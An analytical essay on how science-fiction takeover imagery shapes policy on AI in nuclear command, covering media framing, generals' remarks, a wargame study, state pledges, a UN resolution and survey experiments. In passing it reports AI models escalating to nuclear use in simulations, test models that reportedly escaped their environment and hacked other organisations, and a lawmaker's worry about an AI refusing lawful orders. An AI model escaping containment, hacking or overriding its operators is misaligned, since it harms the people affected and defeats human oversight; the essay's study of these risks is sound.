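*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reviews an analysis by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. They found growing concern about losing control of AI, but also hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news from before and after ChatGPT's release. Frames related to danger rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, an increase of about a quarter. The study defines a frame as a type of situation that a word calls up, so a single word such as "harm" or "safe" can register one. Most sentences also call up several ordinary frames, so the low percentages don't mean that little of the coverage was about danger. The danger group also combined general risk with deception, weapons and crime.

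Broad categories like this are a recurring problem. Another study in the same review sorted AI news into four narratives, one of which was existential risk. That category could include both a war started by a rogue machine and a war started by a president who believed a false warning, but the critics' whole argument depends on distinguishing the two.

For military AI, the evidence is mostly experts' impressions. Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), was "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influence debate on autonomous weapons. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says popular culture has "huge power" over people's thinking. *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, an essay from the New Paradigms Forum, complains that policy debates have to struggle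 through endless *Terminator* tropes. Because these writers disagree about much else, their agreement that the films are everywhere is some evidence, but none of them counts how often the films come up.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter examined who brings up the films. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) used interviews and observation to study the campaign against "killer robots". In a related blog post, *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter reported that most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers, not from the campaign groups. If so, a count of newspaper articles would exaggerate how much the campaigners themselves relied on fiction, though it would still be a fair guide to what legislators read.

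### General Selva's "Terminator conundrum"

The best-known official use of the image came from General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in January 2016. According to the Brookings Institution transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), the moderator had asked about uncrewed vehicles. Selva replied that the United States could already build autonomous ones and would have to decide whether it wanted them to attack an enemy. He used the term "terminator conundrum" for what happens when such a machine can kill and has an intelligence of its own, and he asked how anyone would document that intelligence or know with certainty what the machine was going to do.

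Selva used the film to raise an alarm about battlefield weapons, not nuclear launch, and called for a national and international debate. Beyond who gives the order, Selva raised questions about testing and predictability, which also matter for warning software. Selva's own answer addressed only the decision to attack, which a human would have to make even if a weapon could learn to identify the target. Selva also welcomed AI that would speed up warfighting and mine data about an opponent, and saw no conundrum in those uses.

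Earlier in the conversation, Selva and the moderator had discussed command networks that must survive a nuclear attack. Selva wanted these networks to be able to react to outside interference by themselves, and thought this would require some AI. The moderator made a remark about budgets and moved on to robots. This looks like a small example of what the critics describe, since Selva and the moderator spent several minutes on the armed robot and almost none on AI in the nuclear network. But the film can't have caused the imbalance, because the moderator had announced the robotics question before Selva mentioned *The Terminator*.

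Journalists later made Selva's words sound closer to the takeover image. In August 2016, according to the Washington Free Beacon, Selva said technologists expected that in about a decade there would be a fully robotic system able to decide for itself whether to carry out lethal operations. In the *Christian Science Monitor*, Mulrine Grobe (2016), in *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously*, began with a military network that becomes self-aware, sees humans as the enemy and attacks, and wrote that Selva considered this not too far-fetched. In the remarks quoted in the two reports, Selva describes a machine that people would build to make decisions about killing, and does not predict self-awareness or hostility.

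### General Cotton's joke

General Anthony Cotton of Strategic Command used fiction for the opposite purpose. Some people took his October 2024 speech, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), to mean that AI should decide on nuclear use, although he had explicitly ruled that out. Cotton rejected that reading the next month at an event transcribed in CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), where he also told what he called a "little joke". He asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*, described its computer, WOPR, as "that AI machine that everyone is scared about", and promised that Strategic Command would never have one.

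The Washington Times (2024) had reported Cotton making the same comparison to journalists in August, so the remark was not spontaneous. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* also used the comparison in the headline of *STRATCOM Boss* (2024).

Cotton's reassurance was about who launches nuclear weapons. Just before the joke, Cotton had explained that Strategic Command wants AI to help it give a president options for carrying out an objective in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. This could relieve decision compression by leaving the president more time to think. It could also remove the hours in which planners would have noticed a bad assumption, and leave a commander presenting machine-assisted options that nobody had properly examined. Denying that WOPR exists does not address that danger. Such jokes may be attractive because, as Carpenter's blog post notes, the silliness of science-fiction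 metaphors can take the edge off an argument.

After the joke, the moderator still asked about testing, evaluation and ethics. Cotton replied that the command had written down its dos and don'ts for AI, but he did not describe them. Reporters can also mention films and still cover other risks. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* mentions *WarGames* and *The Terminator* alongside concerns about the accuracy of AI models.

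Selva's and Cotton's remarks show that the image is familiar enough for senior officers to use it without much explanation, and that Cotton felt a need to answer it. But two generals are a tiny sample, and their best-known remarks are the ones most likely to mention a film.

### The King's College London simulations

The widely reported King's study, published in February 2026, can be compared directly with its headlines. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

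Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. With a small probability, the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended.

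| Event | Games out of 21 |
|---|---|
| At least one side made a nuclear signal, such as an alert | 21 (100%) |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 20 (95%) |
| Tactical nuclear use | 20 (95%) |
| Threats of strategic nuclear strikes | 16 (76%) |
| All-out nuclear war | apparently 2 (10%) |

The figure of 95% therefore refers to two different findings. The only game without tactical use was the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself, where neither side went beyond signalling. Payne numbered the options by severity and counted everything from 450 upward as tactical use. If this is a simple cut-off, the count could include a game with only a threat of strategic strikes, which is numbered 850.

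Counting each side separately, all-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation's accident rule raised both to all-out war.

The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but the scoring gave them little reason to. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. The study also had no human players for comparison under the same rules.

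The finding most relevant to the less visible risks is that GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its share of wins rose from zero to 75% when it had a deadline. A test without a deadline would have made the model look cautious. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for working out each move, so this isn't quite decision compression. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the story. But the result gives planners reason to worry that a model could advise restraint in an exercise and escalation in a crisis.

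Payne assigned the models in the study the role of leader, so none of them took control. Payne wrote that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Payne's practical concern is AI that helps people select targets, assess escalation or communicate in a crisis.

### From paper to headline

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the signalling figure in its headline and then quoted Payne on tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. It explained the deadline effect and called it one of the most policy-relevant findings. Its pictures showed a ruined city and a burning globe above a robotic hand.

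Some outlets confused the figures. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first reported that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, then gave 95% as the figure for signalling. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75% and strategic threats at about half, both well below Payne's numbers. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* was more exact, specifying 20 of 21 matches, but its headline also attributed three strategic strikes to the models without mentioning that accidents caused two of them.

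Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) had the most dramatic wording. A reader who saw only that headline might well imagine a machine able to launch nuclear weapons. But the article immediately explained that armed forces already use AI for decision support, and quoted Payne saying that no one is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos". The blogger Doug Belshaw took the same message from the study in *It's so over*, where he doubted that countries would officially hand their arsenals to AI but was sure it would play some part in the chain of decisions.

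The coverage supports a weaker version of the critics' claim. Headlines and pictures emphasised machines using nuclear weapons, but several of the articles themselves discussed advice and deadlines. How much this matters depends on whether officials and voters read past the headlines, and the articles cannot show whether they do.

### What lawmakers took from it

No lawmaker appears to have cited the King's study in support of a launch rule. The study could have had some influence, since Senator Slotkin introduced the first of the 2026 bills less than three weeks after the headlines. But members of Congress had been proposing launch bans since 2023, so the idea didn't come from the study. Researchers did notice it, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a test of how language models behave in nuclear scenarios, cites it.

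Seven weeks after the coverage, members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. The news report on it, the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), mentions neither the study nor nuclear launch. Members raised leaks of government data, fake pornography, energy use and the use of AI in the war with Iran. Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might refuse to let American forces use lethal force because it judged the action immoral, which is nearly the opposite of the takeover image. Of the eight members named in the report, only Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might lead to "our own destruction", but the word "destruction" appeared in the headline.

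Members of Congress who worried about AI escaping control could point to recent events. Many at the roundtable were anxious about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted access to because of its hacking ability. On 10 August several members asked the Speaker of the House for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), cited announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that models under test, including one that reportedly escaped its test environment, had hacked other organisations.

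## What states have pledged, and what the pledges leave out

By mid-2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had publicly said in some form that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea had made no clear statement. No treaty or inspector enforces these pledges. Their wording matters for the critics' claim because a pledge about who gives the order addresses only scenario A, while one that also covers warnings and advice could have some effect on B and C.

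### The broad wording of 2022

In June 2022 the British government promised to keep its nuclear weapons under "human political control" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. Two months later Britain, France and the United States went further in a joint paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to the Arms Control Association, which has collected these statements, they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Pentagon made the same promise about the president's decisions, and specified that it covered both starting and ending nuclear use.

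The word "informing" means that the promise covers the warnings and advice that lead up to the president's order, as well as the order itself. In scenario B, the promise would bar a program from sending its warning straight to the president. But the three governments promised only that a person would take part, so an officer who believes a false warning and passes it on has still kept the promise.

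Whether the wording covers scenario C depends on the meaning of "critical". In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that states had not yet fully worked out which actions the word covers. An intelligence summary that convinces a leader that war is coming is critical in any ordinary sense, but the agency that wrote it may not regard its software as part of a nuclear decision.

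In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials explained how the sentence got into the posture review. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the national commission on AI, suggested in mid-2021 that the White House rule out using AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would use AI that way. McGuire thinks the sentence slipped through almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, recalled that many nuclear specialists were then more worried about late and expensive weapons programmes and did not see why they needed to discuss AI.

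This is a recollection from years later, by people with some reason to be proud of the result, but it is specific and unflattering enough to be credible. It doesn't fit well with the idea that the takeover image already dominated official thinking, since people preoccupied with Skynet would hardly have been puzzled by a promise to prevent it. It fits better with the explanation that launch rules succeed because they require little of states and nobody bothers to oppose them. Vaddi mentions *Terminator 2* and *WarGames* as part of the subject's long history, but neither official says the films inspired the sentence. The image could still have influenced the commission, whose recommendation came first.

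### A sentence that disappeared

The State Department repeated the 2022 wording in the first version of its 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. But Kimball (2026) points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the version the United States later asked other governments to support contains no such sentence.

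The objection came from states without nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from these states worried in closed meetings that promising human control would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. These officials saw the main danger as a nuclear weapon in anyone's hands, and a rule about machines seemed to distract from it. Their complaint resembles the critics' argument about displacement, except that the officials thought the launch rule drew attention away from disarmament rather than from faulty warnings.

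The Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, repeated the sentence. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were among the states that endorsed it. Diplomats had therefore kept the phrase "informing and executing" in use for two years. By then the United States was also well into negotiations with China, which were more difficult.

### Biden and Xi

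On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement does not cover the information behind the decision or the actions that carry it out. They also spoke of considering the risks of military AI carefully and developing it prudently, which could mean almost anything. In scenarios B and C a human makes the decision, so either disaster could happen even if both leaders kept their word.

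The United States had worked for about two years to get China to say this much. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into both sides' accounts of a meeting counts as a win in arms control with China, but he would not call the result an agreement. McGuire added that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

The sentence seems to be so narrow because American officials needed a rival's consent to it. They used broader wording when they wrote for themselves or with allies. If a preoccupation with rogue machines had narrowed their view of the problem, their own documents should have become narrower too, but the United States still included "informing" in the report it prepared for the 2026 NPT conference.

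Even the scope of "the decision" is open to argument. McGuire considers it essential that a human makes the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that AI might make many of the later ones. Vaddi imagines a president approving one strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack mobile missile launchers without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works like this today. The 2024 sentence would arguably permit such weapons, because a human made the decision, but the 2022 wording probably would not, because finding and attacking the launchers is part of executing that decision.

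### The statements of 2025 and 2026

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for human beings to take ultimate responsibility and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" in order "to prevent unauthorized actions". This covers more equipment than the Biden–Xi sentence, but does not address the quality of the information a leader receives. It also comes closest of the pledges to the image of a full machine takeover, because it mentions actions that nobody authorised as well as decisions that a government might delegate.

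Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse the principle. In treaty language, that term usually means the five powers recognised under the NPT, which exclude Pakistan, so the statement is clearer about what others should do than about Pakistan's own plans. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would stay under human control.

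Russia reported to the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include warning systems. But "decisive" is weaker than it looks, because an official who switches on an automatic system in a crisis has arguably played the decisive role. This matters most for Russia because of its Perimeter system.

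The Trump administration's report to that conference promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. It left out the phrase "all actions critical to", with which the Biden administration had promised a human for each critical action. A single officer somewhere in the warning process might satisfy the new version. The drafters may have just wanted a shorter sentence, and the Arms Control Association treats the two versions as the same policy.

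The table applies the pledges to the three scenarios, with scenario A in its delegated form.

| Pledge | Scenario A: machine orders a launch | Scenario B: false warning | Scenario C: corrupted intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–British–French paper and US posture review, 2022 | Ruled out | A human must take part in the warning, but may believe it | Covered only if the summary counts as "critical" |
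| Seoul summit text, 2024 | Ruled out | Same | Same |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Ruled out | Untouched | Untouched |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Ruled out, along with unauthorised actions | Untouched, unless a warning system counts as a weapons system | Untouched |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Ruled out | Untouched | Untouched |
| Russian report, 2026 | Apparently ruled out, but perhaps not if a human activates the system | Unclear | Unclear |
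| US report, 2026 | Ruled out | A human must take part at some point | Possibly covered |

No state has promised a minimum time for a decision, a second source of evidence or a test of how often its officers accept bad advice. A state could keep every pledge in the table and still have only seconds to assess an incoming missile. According to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, whom Su and colleagues cite, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds in May 2025 to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

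### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems on 1 December 2025. The resolution does not bind states, but it is a useful test because it both describes the dangers and proposes a remedy.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers dangers beyond a machine ordering a launch. In it, member states expressed concern about distorted decision-making and "shortened action and response windows". They also mentioned malfunctions, intrusion, and inaccurate or misleading outputs, any of which could lead to accidental or unintended nuclear use.

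The resolution also mentions automation bias, the tendency of people to trust software too readily, but oddly places the fault in the software. It refers to "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design". The drafters may have combined two different problems, or shortened a longer explanation until it lost its meaning.

The Assembly's remedy is much narrower than the list of dangers. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming this and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked for common understandings and confidence-building measures to ensure human control. It did not ask for longer decision times, independent sensors or realistic tests.

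The American launch bill of 2023 also follows broad findings with a narrow ban. The UN drafters named the less visible risks but then returned to human control as the remedy, perhaps because they thought it would help with all the listed risks, or because it was the one most governments could accept. The resolution supports the claim that policy concentrates on human control, but weakens the claim that a picture of rogue machines has hidden the other risks from diplomats.

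Some rhetoric at the UN is closer to the takeover image. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes Secretary-General António Guterres telling the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". He said this about six weeks before a General Assembly committee approved the resolution, whose text is much more prosaic.

### Why nuclear states voted against it

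The resolution passed with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons.

The American, British and French votes on the resolution look strange because all three states had already pledged human control. The resolution even noted the French and British policy of keeping humans involved in informing and executing decisions. The three states therefore can't have objected to the basic principle.

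The foundation's analysts, Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat, think the major nuclear states wanted to avoid future commitments that might restrict them. The committee approved a separate resolution on military AI in general the same day. American diplomats said they opposed that resolution because it could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. They may have had the same objection to the nuclear text, but they were explaining their position on the general resolution. The objection also can't account for how France and Britain voted on the nuclear text, since neither voted against the general resolution.

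France and Britain therefore probably object to something specific to the nuclear text. They may object to its treatment of disarmament. The resolution begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it presents human control as an interim measure. A government that plans to keep its nuclear weapons might oppose that language regardless of what followed it. Or they may object to the request that states publish their policies and report them to international forums, though the drafters made the reporting voluntary and allowed exceptions for national security.

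The vote is consistent with the explanation that states pledge what requires little of them, but it is weak evidence for it, because the resolution would also have required very little of the nuclear states in practice. They seem to have resisted giving other countries a say in the matter. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session, so the nuclear states could not treat the vote as final.

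### Two opportunities in 2026

The NPT review conference in spring 2026 gave the five recognised nuclear powers a chance to agree on a common sentence. In mid-May, during the conference, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) referred to reports of an emerging consensus, but the conference ended without one, as the previous two had. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, blames the five powers for removing any passage that committed them to disarmament negotiations, or even to urgent discussions. Disagreement over nuclear weapons themselves prevented any joint statement, including one on AI, so the American and Russian promises on human control appear only in each country's separate report.

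On 15 September, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, who had led the 2023 launch bill, asked Trump to get a commitment from Xi during Xi's visit to Washington that month. "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote, in a letter quoted by The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). They did not ask for anything on warning systems, decision time or false information. Xi had already affirmed human control with Biden, so the letter could at most have led him to repeat that pledge with Trump.

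According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed at the summit to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces agreed to complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China's list does not mention nuclear launch, though Xi did call for AI in general to remain under human control, according to China's account of the talks, cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

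The channel could help in scenario C, because a leader who saw a fabricated video of a rival commander could ask the other side about it. It would help less in scenario B, where the president has ten minutes and little reason to believe a denial. Much depends on details the governments have not announced. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

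Two legislators asked for a launch pledge, but in September the presidents agreed instead on a way to talk about accidents. At least on this occasion, interest in launch authority did not prevent action on a different risk, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

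### Why the pledges are so short

Governments can make a short pledge without defining its terms, and they disagree even about what a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system is. Su and colleagues explain that in China NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the American definition covers everything from situational awareness to the management of forces. If officials from both countries promised human control of NC3, they would be promising different things.

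States also disagree about "human control". Russia has told the UN that it considers human control of AI weapons an important constraint, but it opposes putting the terms "meaningful human control" or "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon prefers to speak of appropriate human judgement. Britain holds that the right degree of involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A pledge that specified how much a human must know would reopen all these arguments.

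Diplomats have described human control in more detail when discussing autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 UN report on these weapons, summarised by Su and colleagues, states thought that an operator needed enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. The operator also had to be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets and duration of an attack, change the mission and switch the system off. Nuclear pledges also use the language of human control, which supports the idea that their wording is partly inherited from that debate. But they omit the requirement for sufficient information, which bears most directly on scenarios B and C. Inherited wording can explain why diplomats talk about control, but not why they left out this more demanding requirement.

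Secrecy helps explain the omission. Vaddi says that how each country integrates AI into its armed forces is a closely guarded secret. A government that promised to test its warning software against fake data would invite questions about how the software works and when it fails, and an adversary would want the answers. Israel has an additional problem because it does not openly acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

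Nobody knows how to verify the longer promises either. Kimball argues that countries could check a freeze on missile launchers from a distance relatively easily, using their own intelligence. But satellites can't show whether an officer questioned a recommendation before passing it on. Even an inspector inside the command post would learn little if programmers could change the software the next day. The promise that only humans will order a launch is also hard to verify, but a state that never wanted an automatic launch has little reason to break it.

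Some governments also want to stay free to use AI in ways that a broader pledge would rule out. McGuire calls the idea of "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to bring great benefits to early warning and detection. On this view, the pledge is deliberately narrow because it reserves for humans the one decision they must make and leaves the rest open to useful technology. Policymakers could choose such a pledge while fully aware of the less visible risks.

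Disagreement is another obstacle, because each clause added to a joint statement is one more point on which the two sides can disagree. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the United States claimed that the two countries shared a goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements did not confirm it, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

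### A first step or false comfort

Defenders think the pledges have built a norm. In 2022 only three nuclear states had made such a promise, and by 2026 seven had made some version of it. Chatham House considers the Biden–Xi statement helpful because it reduced concern that major powers might automate nuclear decisions and, perhaps more importantly, because it showed that they could agree on the subject at all. Its commentary proposed using the May 2026 summit to reaffirm the statement and then discuss AI errors, escalation and a possible hotline. Four months later the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

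That sequence is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the pledge led to the channel. The American team had suggested a hotline before the May summit, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on it in September alongside other pre-summit business. By then there were many other reasons to worry about AI incidents, including the models that had hacked other organisations during tests. Seven states have made such pledges, but the pledges may not have changed anyone's behaviour if none of those states wanted an automatic launch anyway.

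McGuire offers a different defence, that the pledge is worth having even if it leads to no further talks. McGuire considers a stressful few minutes for the president a small burden compared with the risk of a machine starting a nuclear war, and adds that the American system has backups in case an attack kills the president.

Opponents reply that the pledges reassure people about the wrong thing. Su and colleagues cite experts who say that, without benchmarks and rules to support them, the pledges provide "little more than an illusion of safety". The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control would mean if leaders relied on assessments written by AI, or if AI had left them so little time that they needed its help to keep up. A government in that position could keep its pledge and still lose most of the human control the pledge was meant to protect.

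Some evidence suggests that officials use the pledge as a general reassurance. Vaddi recalls that during the dispute with Anthropic, which was mainly about surveillance and autonomous weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human would remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was true and perhaps relevant to a reporter's question, but it did not address Anthropic's concerns. McGuire also remembers looking for other decisions that should always remain human, after the commission had settled on nuclear use, and finding no clear candidate. The Pentagon was uncomfortable with setting another limit because it expected such large advantages from automation.

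In July 2026, almost four years after the joint paper, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear states about how to put human control into practice. This is the best evidence that pledges don't naturally lead to further talks, though the dialogue announced in September may change that.

Critics who say the pledges create false comfort would need to show that they reduced the effort put into other risks, and there is little sign of that. The organisations that call the pledges inadequate, including Kimball's, regularly cite them when asking for more, and most want to keep them. Resolution 80/23 also placed the pledges beside a list of less visible risks. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient, a position that many defenders of the pledges could accept.

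### Proposals beyond launch authority

Kimball was speaking to a gathering of Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and people from AI companies, held at Castel Gandolfo in Italy in July 2026. Participants issued a Rome Declaration that called on governments, AI developers, researchers and the international community to "act now". The Arms Control Association newsletter *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) presented the appeal together with a warning from AI company leaders that automated AI research might soon produce systems nobody could understand or control. Kimball's speech dealt mostly with haste, automation bias, poisoned data and false confidence. People at the same event could evidently worry about both runaway AI and a misled president, but an audience of committed experts is weak evidence of how ordinary legislators divide their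 attention.

The association's Firebreaks project, which Kimball described there, would have nuclear states enforce human control by building barriers into their command systems that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. They would physically disconnect warning algorithms from the systems that carry out a launch, and keep AI software from choosing nuclear targets, including during a war. Physical disconnection guards against software taking unauthorised control better than any pledge could, because it does not depend on the software or its owners behaving as promised. It would not prevent scenario B, in which the president believes the warning and orders a launch.

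Kimball therefore also proposes that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give a leader more time to find out whether a warning was real. States would also report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. Moving away from prompt retaliation would do more to address scenario B than anything the nuclear states have promised, and it would require them to change how they plan to fight a nuclear war.

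Su and colleagues suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as one step that rivals might accept sooner. The ban would have to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, or states could evade it by relabelling them. No autonomous nuclear weapon is thought to be in service, although Russia is allegedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. McGuire would probably accept a similar limit. Like the launch pledge, the ban is attractive because most states would give up little, but it would not affect the advice a leader receives.

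Su and colleagues' other ideas come closer to addressing the less visible risks. Nuclear states could tell one another which uses of AI they find most threatening, agree on testing standards, and adapt existing hotlines to cover accidents involving AI. They could also agree on rules for encounters between AI-enabled forces, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for ships and aircraft in 1972 and for dangerous military activities in 1989. Such rules govern behaviour the other side can observe, which avoids part of the verification problem. Su and colleagues also suggest a possible shutdown mechanism, modelled on a commitment by AI companies. This seems riskier in a nuclear system, because an adversary who could trigger it might disable a country's deterrent.

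The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct regular, independent fail-safe reviews of the kind Congress ordered in the United States, but with AI as a central concern. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately before use. The initiative doubts that either is still true. It also says that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a useful review would need both kinds of expert.

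These reviews could examine scenario B in detail, and scenario C if their scope included intelligence systems outside the formal nuclear chain. They also avoid most of the diplomatic obstacles, because a government can review its own systems without agreeing on definitions with a rival, revealing its secrets or letting in foreign inspectors. But other countries would have to take its word that it had done the review thoroughly and fixed the problems it found.

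## Survey experiments on fiction, fear and displaced concern

Bills, transcripts and pledges record what policymakers did, but not what they would have done if they had never heard of Skynet. Survey experiments come closer to showing this, because researchers can give a story to some people and not to others.

### How random assignment isolates a cause

In a typical survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns respondents to groups. Each group reads a different text, and then everyone answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and taste in films. Horowitz (2016) explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that if only the tested wording differs between the groups, a researcher can be confident that the wording accounts for the difference in their answers.

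Suppose that 500 people read a takeover story and 500 read something neutral. Afterwards, 60% of the first group and 50% of the second support a launch-authority rule. The estimated effect is

60% − 50% = 10 percentage points.

With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about six points only one time in 20. A ten-point gap is therefore probably real, but the experiment could easily miss a true effect of three points, so "no significant effect" may just mean that the effect was too small to detect.

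Researchers can't randomly assign people's past viewing, so if science fiction fans dislike armed robots, the films may have persuaded them, or some trait may explain both the viewing and the dislike. Even when an experiment does assign exposure, most adults in the comparison group have already seen the takeover image, so it usually measures the effect of one more reminder, not of decades of films.

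### Science fiction fans and everyone else

Carpenter had traced most of the science-fiction framing of the "killer robots" debate to the media. Carpenter and the political scientist Kevin Young later tested whether such framing changes minds, in a study they published in 2018 and summarised for the politics website Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, varying the order of the questions and whether the questions called the weapons "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Half the sample first ticked the films and television series they had seen on a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. The other half gave their views on the weapons first.

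In the sample as a whole, neither the scary name nor a reminder of the films significantly changed opposition to autonomous weapons. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to them, especially if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter describe the effect as strong, but found it only among the most devoted viewers.

Science fiction fans' greater opposition is only a correlation, because Young and Carpenter did not randomly assign people to watch science fiction. They randomised the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction among fans who answered the film questions first is better evidence that being reminded of the films mattered. However, that result depends on a small part of a sample of 1,000, which makes a fluke more likely.

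When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill. This is weak evidence that films didn't influence them, because people often can't tell where their opinions came from.

The study suggests that mentioning *The Terminator* is not enough to frighten the public into supporting a ban. It is weaker evidence about policymakers, because an average over 1,000 citizens can hide a few people who respond strongly, and one of those few might be in a position to act. Reagan, a former film actor, is an example. The study also covered weapons that choose their own targets in battle, not nuclear launch.

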